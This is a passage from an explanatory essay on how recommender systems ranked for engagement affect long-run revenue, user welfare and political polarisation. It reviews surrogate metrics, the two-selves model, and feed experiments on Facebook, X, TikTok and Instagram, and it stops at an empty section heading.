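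But two months is not very long, and for a company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, a 5 per cent rate of disagreement would change 500 decisions. An effect can also keep its sign but lose most of its size, which matters when a feature has drawbacks to weigh against its benefits. At Pinterest, adding notification badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent.

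The reversals occur mainly with changes to content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including those that demote clickbait and pages built mainly to carry ads. After a month, the group was more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

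These results all concern use, not revenue. For revenue, the workshop's participants pointed to games that press players hard for money and then lose them, although Sigerson and colleagues list no experiment on a game among the published evidence for reversals. They also mention pricing tests at Airbnb, where the number of days left before a stay can bias a short test enough to reverse the sign of its result.

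Managers can therefore trust a short test more for a layout change than for one that lowers quality to get more clicks or show more ads. But an algorithm that optimises clicks or short-run revenue will select the second kind of change.

### Predicting next year's revenue from this fortnight's clicks

A company that can't wait a year can try to predict the long-run effect from early measurements, which statisticians call surrogates. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for heart attacks to occur.

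The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate has to satisfy. Let W be the treatment (say, extra ads), S the surrogate (ad clicks in the first two weeks) and Y the outcome (revenue over the next year). The core of the Prentice condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The condition means that once we know S, also knowing W doesn't help us predict Y. If two groups of users clicked on the same number of ads in the first fortnight, but only one group was shown extra ads, both should bring in the same revenue on average over the following year. If the group shown extra ads brings in less, the ads have affected revenue in some way that the clicks don't capture.

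One measurement will seldom capture every route. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a surrogate index, which takes three steps:

1. Find past data that contain both the early measurements S and the long-run outcome Y, and fit a model that predicts Y from S and from users' background characteristics X. The prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the index.
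2. Run a short A/B test, measure S and X for every user in it, and calculate each user's index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

The company doesn't need to observe Y in the new experiment, but it must make strong assumptions. The treatment must affect Y only through the measurements in the index, which is the Prentice condition again. The past relationship between S and Y must be causal rather than the result of a hidden trait of users. That relationship must also hold for the people and the product in the new experiment. Sigerson and colleagues report that many of the workshop's participants found these assumptions dubious for their own platforms.

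This method can predict a gain when the true effect is a loss. In an invented example, each ad click in a company's past data comes with $0.20 of extra revenue over the following year. Showing more ads brings 10 more clicks, so the predicted gain is 10 × $0.20 = $2. But the ads also annoy some users, who visit less often, and this costs the company $4 over the year. Even if each click really does cause $0.20 of extra revenue, the true effect is $2 − $4 = −$2. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which the treatment (more ads) raises the surrogate (clicks) and the surrogate raises revenue, but the treatment still lowers revenue.

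The prediction is wrong because it leaves out the effect of users' annoyance on later revenue. A bigger A/B test would not fix this, because the test has already measured the 10 clicks correctly. Suppose the company also counts visits, and finds that users with extra ads make 8 fewer visits in the first fortnight. If past data, with clicks held constant, link each visit to $0.50 of later revenue, the new index predicts (10 × $0.20) − (8 × $0.50) = −$2, which is correct. Bing prefers sessions for the same reason. Counting visits works only if annoyance reduces them within the fortnight, and on many services retention takes months to respond.

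Hidden traits of users cause a different error. People with plenty of free time click more this week and are also more likely to be around next year, so a model trained on past data will attribute some of the effect of free time to clicks. Researchers used Pandora's long experiment to check how serious this error is, by comparing predictions from ordinary data with the effects measured by randomising. Sigerson and colleagues report that the predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls and other standard corrections.

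Biased predictions may still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop had found that launch decisions based on such an index mostly agreed with decisions based on the long-run outcome. Even so, participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, where randomisation removes much of the confounding. Learning them requires many long experiments, which few platforms have. Google's model of ads blindness was learned this way, and its main difficulty was a shortage of data.

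In practice, the early value of the metric a company cares about is often hard to improve on as a surrogate for its long-term value. For example, a company can predict a change's effect on next year's visits from its effect on this fortnight's visits. Sigerson and colleagues make an exception for revenue on services where it conflicts with engagement in the short term. Bing's bug is a good example, since early revenue rose by 30 per cent.

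### Two proxies from 2026

Designers can't easily trace a user's return next month to one item, so companies have begun to train rankers on "downstream" rewards. These are behaviours that companies can record soon after a recommendation and that seem to predict longer-term outcomes.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest picks these rewards. They took users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded a rise to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of these users made the change. A model trained to predict it from their behaviour had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

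Users who clicked more than they usually did tended to be more active later, but those who clicked on a larger share of the images they were shown than usual tended to be less active. Saving images and moving from one image to related ones went with more activity later, whether measured as counts or as shares of images shown. The high click counts seem to have reflected days of broad, shallow browsing.

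Pinterest then rewarded its ranker for items that led to further saves, downloads or screenshots. In tests lasting three to four weeks, a version based on downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. It also raised the number of "successful sessions", those with at least one action such as a save, a click or a download, by 0.36 per cent. The small rise in weekly users is the more persuasive result, because the ranker was trained to produce some of the actions that define a successful session.

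One reward at Pinterest initially penalised items that people opened and left within a second. Overall results on the home page improved, but over a longer period, engagement and retention trended down among less active users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the service. A half-second threshold worked better for less active users. In a month-long test with that setting, the trends in daily and weekly active users stayed positive for both more and less active users.

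Wang and colleagues found a link between deeper actions, longer sessions and earlier return visits, but they describe it as observational. People who save images may simply like Pinterest more. The A/B tests show that the new rankers changed behaviour for a few weeks, but not that the chosen rewards caused the later visits, or that the gains will last a year or bring in any money.

*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, to address the problem that a score can predict sales without raising them. One model is trained to predict a user's spending from the user's characteristics and the average proxy score of the items shown. A second model sets the weights in that score, and is trained to choose those for which a 5 per cent rise in the score would produce the largest predicted rise in spending. When the goal was total spending over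 four days, the second model put an average weight of 0.40 on the predicted probability of a click and spread most of the rest over the probabilities of purchases of various sizes. Nearly all the weight went to clicks when the team made the number of clicks the goal instead.

By the first model's estimate, a 5 per cent rise in the new score would increase spending by 5.3 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for a score trained only to correlate with high spending. The second model was trained to maximise the first one's predictions, so this estimate is not an independent check. The independent evidence is a 41-day A/B test, in which the new score raised the total value of goods sold by 0.36 per cent compared with Taobao's usual sales proxy. The paper gives no margin of error for that figure.

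Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden differences between users could bias the first model's estimates, because it learned from ordinary logs, and that the A/B test does not validate those estimates. They trained the system to maximise spending over periods of at most four days. By comparison, Google needed about three months of treatment for each of its ads blindness studies, and Facebook's group without the clickbait rules was still more active after a month.

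## Does engagement show what users want?

A ranker can bring in lasting revenue and still leave its users worse off. Inferring users' welfare from their clicks and visits relies on revealed preference, the economists' assumption that people's choices show what they want. The main alternative is stated preference, what people say they value when asked. If the two always agreed, a company could use engagement to measure its users' welfare.

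### Two selves with one click history

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host, who wants the guest to be happy, refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or was hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

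Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user sees items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and allows for the time that the impulsive self will waste there. Four quantities determine what happens:

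- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still gets something out of continuing.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the two phases together gives

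items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Here is an invented example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
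| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 14 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 makes visits 40 per cent longer but 40 per cent less valuable, so that a visit lasts about 14 items and is worth 6. A feed that holds the reflective self's interest for longer also produces visits of about 14 items, but each is worth 14. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell these two feeds apart, however many users it includes in its A/B test.

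Counting return visits, as Bing does, also gives little warning in this model. The user comes back as long as a visit is worth anything, so the number of visits stays the same while their value falls from 10 to 1. The user then quits abruptly, just after the longest visits so far. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this user to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

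Moreish content can benefit users, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5, visits last 11 items and are worth 11, so the user has gained from the change. At p = 0.8, visits last 14 items but are worth only 9.2. Value rises with engagement only up to a point, and the length of visits doesn't show where that point is.

The platform in this model wants to make its users happy but fails because it misunderstands their behaviour. A company that gave up advertising would still have this problem if it treated time spent as a measure of satisfaction. But the model shows only that time spent and value to users can diverge, and it assumes that what users want on reflection is always right. Someone who resolves to read serious news and then enjoys an hour of football clips hasn't obviously made a mistake.

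### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

To find out whether real feeds have this problem, researchers need to ask users about the posts they get. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. This chronological list was the baseline because it reflects people's choices of whom to follow, without any ranking by predicted engagement. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted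 to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the political side their author opposed, by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. These figures come from participants' ratings, but the results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets instead.

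Reading the tweets the algorithm selected made people angrier (by 0.27 SD) and a little happier (by 0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted less anger, because platforms test how well their rankers retain users, and people presumably return to a service that makes them feel good.

Participants said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's experiments had already shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. The extra time therefore came with almost no overall gain in how much people wanted the tweets, and with a loss for political ones. This divergence is much milder than in the invented example, where longer visits brought a large loss of value, but it is still evidence against treating time spent as a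 measure of satisfaction.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference in an exploratory analysis, meaning one they hadn't committed to in advance. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for indifference and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

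But the calmer feed showed people less of the other side. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from participants turning down tweets from their opponents and tweets that attacked their own side. Tweets that attacked their opponents remained about as common as before. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new one made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. Participants' preferences were considered answers to a survey, and Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate. They contrast their result with a study of Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

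This drawback may be avoidable. The researchers had picked at random among tweets with the same score. A variant that instead favoured the less hostile of the tied tweets produced a feed with much less hostile material, without showing people more from their own side.

Each person's feeds drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Nobody used the re-ranked feed in daily life, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time with it.

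### Whose values does X promote?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers then estimated how strongly the expression of each value was associated with promotion into the ranked "For You" feed.

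The headline figures are rank correlations, averaged across participants. For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values. The first ranks the values by their importance to that person. The second ranks them by how often they appear in posts from followed accounts, or by how much the algorithm promotes them. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

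The average correlation between users' values and those expressed in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.150 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). It was −0.229 among Democrats and −0.041 among Republicans. The algorithm promoted posts that expressed rule-following, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and the preservation of nature. The correlation is therefore negative for someone who ranks caring near the top and tradition near the bottom.

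A correlation of −0.150 is weak. It describes how ranking changed the mix of posts from accounts that mostly suited people already, so the finished feed could still have suited them fairly well. It doesn't mean that 15 per cent of posts were unwelcome. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. The claim that X's ranking runs against users' values is therefore much better supported for Democrats than for users in general.

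Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. Participants tended to like and repost things that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats. People evidently reply to things they object to. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may then be shown more posts like it and argue with those too.

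The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement, by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those acts were replies, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 of them. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news item about the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

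X may also have changed since 2024. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirms that the algorithm once favoured replies and that angry replies brought people more ragebait. Bier says X has since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that this cut ragebait about tenfold. He gave no data outsiders could use to check this.

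An earlier audit seems to contradict the finding about Democrats. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left friends by about 22 per cent. However, Bouchaud and colleagues classified accounts by their politics, whereas Epstein and colleagues classified posts by the values they expressed. A feed could promote people's political allies and still select those allies' angriest posts. The two studies also covered different periods.

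In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds to match their own values, and the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds on X. An algorithm that worked directly against people's wishes would have produced a strong negative correlation.

### Why people use apps they wish did not exist

Even someone who never acts on impulse can use a service every day and be worse off because it exists. If all of a student's friends make their plans on Instagram, staying away means missing those plans. The student might sensibly open the app every morning and still prefer that it didn't exist.

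Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked each student how much they would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might get a randomly chosen offer, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss an offer worth taking.

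The researchers then asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked students to put a price on having every participant's account deactivated, including their own. The table gives averages for people who used the app.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
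|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Students wanted to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would have paid for everyone to quit together. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay something for this. *Product market traps in social media*, a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), also includes students who didn't use the apps. This raises the average amount that people would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram, because non-users are harmed by being left out and get no benefit from the apps.

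The change of sign follows from what each price measures. The payment needed to leave alone is the difference between using the app and being left out while others use it:

price of leaving alone = value of the app's existence − value of being left out.

Compared with a world without TikTok, its users are on average $24 worse off using the app, but would be $79 worse off if they were left out. They use it because it is the less bad option, by $55.

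A company can increase the payment its users would need to leave without making them better off. If TikTok added a feature that made being left out $10 worse but didn't change users' experience, the payment needed to quit while others stayed would rise from $55 to $65. Use and advertising revenue would hold steady or grow, but users would be no better off and non-users would be worse off. The cash values people put on Facebook access in the long experiment without ads have the same limitation, because they are also the payments people would need to leave while everyone else stays.

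Asking people which posts they want wouldn't reveal the trap either, because their answers, like their clicks, only show what they prefer given that the app exists. A student could approve of every post in the feed and still wish the whole campus would give up the app.

The amounts are uncertain. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may depend on these apps more than other people. Participants saw about a 45 per cent chance that the joint deactivation of Instagram would go ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation did not cause the result.

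Asking users directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app gave different results. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would, well below the 60 per cent who would pay for users to leave together. For Instagram, 57 per cent said they would, above the 46 per cent who would pay. It therefore seems safer to conclude that many users are trapped than to rely on the exact share.

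Some students may simply have disapproved of other people's phone habits. To check, the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps and found that people placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. This is evidence against a general dislike of phones or technology companies, but not against a dislike of social media in particular. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The experiment tested how people value the existence of social media apps, not their ranking algorithms, so it can't show how much a different feed would help.

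### What clicks get right and surveys get wrong

Clicks are still a good way to match people with things they like, which is hard to do any other way when a catalogue has thousands of items. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4 per cent if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. Viewing would also become less diverse.

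Most of this gain seems to come from knowing people's tastes. The researchers compared how likely a user is to watch a title Netflix has recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people already inclined to watch them, and 42 per cent because it picks people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. Only 7 per cent came from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. That last share would have been much larger if Netflix were merely making titles more visible.

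Still, these figures measure viewing, and the two-selves model gives a reason not to equate viewing with value. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, decline to make precise claims about how much users value personalisation.

Evidence from shopping comes closer to measuring welfare. Donnelly and colleagues ran a large field experiment with personalised rankings at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that personalisation brought shoppers substantial gains in consumer surplus compared with showing everyone the same list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and its price. Economists usually infer that worth from people's choices, so the estimate also relies on the assumption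 of revealed preference. That assumption is easier to accept for a sofa than for a feed, since few people buy a sofa on impulse or because their friends have the same one.

Some kinds of engagement are also better evidence of what users want than others. On X, likes and reposts were consistent with users' stated values, but replies mostly were not. A platform could therefore narrow the gap between what it optimises and what users value by giving less weight to replies, without surveying its users.

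Stated preferences have faults of their own. People may give answers that make them look thoughtful, ask for things they won't want once they get them, or answer on behalf of others. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed would put first, but their choices partly reflected concerns about what others should see. They also considered the balance of the whole feed, which questions about single posts can't capture. Ziv Epstein himself told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", in which everything people see agrees with what they already believe.

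A ranker can use both engagement and survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer survey questions about posts and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. But survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are scarcer, and engagement still dominates the rankings. Companies that sell advertising also face a commercial obstacle, because people may spend less time on a feed they prefer.

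## Does ranking for engagement change society?

Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that a feed ranked for engagement can make people angry while they read it, but it may not change what they believe a month later. To learn whether such effects last, researchers have altered the feeds of thousands of real users for days or months and then asked them about politics.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. People can disagree about immigration without disliking each other, so a feed might change their opinions without changing this gap, or change the gap without changing their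 opinions.

### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics work with its researchers to change the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of these users from the default ranking to a chronological feed for three months, starting on 24 September.

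Switching to the chronological feed cut people's time on the platform by about a fifth. People who kept the algorithm spent 73 per cent more time per day on the platform than the average active American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary from one of the research centres behind the project. The 73 per cent figure also means that the volunteers were unusually heavy users.

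The content also changed, partly for the worse. On Facebook, uncivil posts, normally about 3.2 per cent of the feed, fell by 43 per cent. But political content rose by 15 per cent, and content from untrustworthy sources, normally about 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 69 per cent.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two companion experiments on Facebook also had no detectable effect on polarisation. One cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The other removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news.

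These null results may have several causes. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists some that the researchers proposed, including that three months may be too short and that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and could pass on what they found there. Another possible reason is that politics made up only 13.5 per cent of what participants saw on Facebook. The social scientist Kevin Munger points out that some people given the chronological feed mostly stopped using the platform. For them, the experiment tested the effect of leaving Facebook rather than of reading a different feed.

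Another part of the project, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, directly tested the effect of leaving by having some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump by 0.026 units on the study's scale of votes. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, this result just missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

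### What Meta changed during the experiment

Meta altered its default algorithm while the study was running. After the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group therefore saw an unusual version of Facebook. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate how much the emergency measures mattered. Between election day and early March, untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by around 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (equivalently, the chronological feed contained 69 per cent more). Some of that difference may come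 from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal algorithm.

A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures could have widened the gap between the feeds. Suppose the algorithmic feed contained 1 unit of untrustworthy content and the chronological feed 1.69. If the measures had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent throughout the study, it would otherwise have been 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32, and the chronological feed would still have contained 28 per cent more. The correction should be smaller than this because the measures overlapped with only about the last seven of the study's thirteen weeks. However, a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of their effect, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The chronological feed probably contained more of it than Facebook's normal feed, but perhaps by much less than the published figure.

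The null result on attitudes is also weaker evidence that the ordinary algorithm is politically harmless, because Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had made more cautious for part of the time. They had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

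### Switching the algorithm on at X

Everyone in the Facebook experiment was already used to the algorithm, and switching it off years later may do little if most of its influence comes early. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test switching the algorithm on as well as off, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24 per cent of their participants had chosen the chronological one.

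In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the significant ones.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06, not significant |
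| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
| Party identity and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small but would be noticeable in an opinion poll. About 25 per cent of people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

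Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching it on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The estimate for switching it off was 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so a full reversal is very unlikely. A shortage of participants can't explain this result, since 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

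Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to. A browser extension recorded what some participants would see on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one had about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts and 27 per cent more posts from political activists, but 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed went on to follow more conservative activists. Those activists' posts would still appear if they later turned the algorithm off, because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts.

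To check this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. X's algorithm doesn't choose the posts in these feeds, so a difference between the randomised groups must come from whom people follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who switched to the algorithm than for those who did not. The interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. No such difference existed before the experiment.

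The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not move anyone from a chronological feed to the algorithm and then back. The people who switched the algorithm off were a separate group, most of whom had presumably never changed X's default setting. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such traits made little difference to the results. But Gauthier and colleagues admit that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

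It is also unclear how much of the conservative shift comes from ranking for engagement, because the experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole. The algorithm did favour popular posts, with those on its feed averaging 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An engagement ranker on another platform might favour the left, or neither side. The opinion changes also appeared concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

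### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a study that Science published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one aspect of X's feed. Their browser extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6 per cent of participants' feeds.

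The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days with normal feeds, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent, and inserted extra ones for others, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent. The two experiments had separate control groups.

A day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But two separate experiments gave results in opposite directions, as one would expect if hostile posts affect people's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to three or more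 years of the long-term change in American attitudes. That comparison is only about size, because nobody measured whether the shifts lasted through the following week.

Showing participants fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, visits, reposts or likes, and the study concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. That may be too optimistic. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a drop of about a sixth in the rate of likes would worry a company that ranks by engagement.

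*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, gives a better idea of the commercial cost. It tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. For up to six months around the 2024 election, each of the 9,386 participants saw feeds ordered by one of these rankers or, in the control group, by the platforms' own ranking. One ranker promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

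Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five rankers. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt colder towards their own party, so their feelings towards the other party warmed by less than 1.5 degrees. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level, but with ten primary outcomes, one such result can easily arise by chance. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, which is a better reason to believe the result.

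Less hostile feeds don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking had not maximised the time people spent there, since an outside team increased it without trying to. However, these figures cover only desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones.

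### An engagement feed that outsiders built

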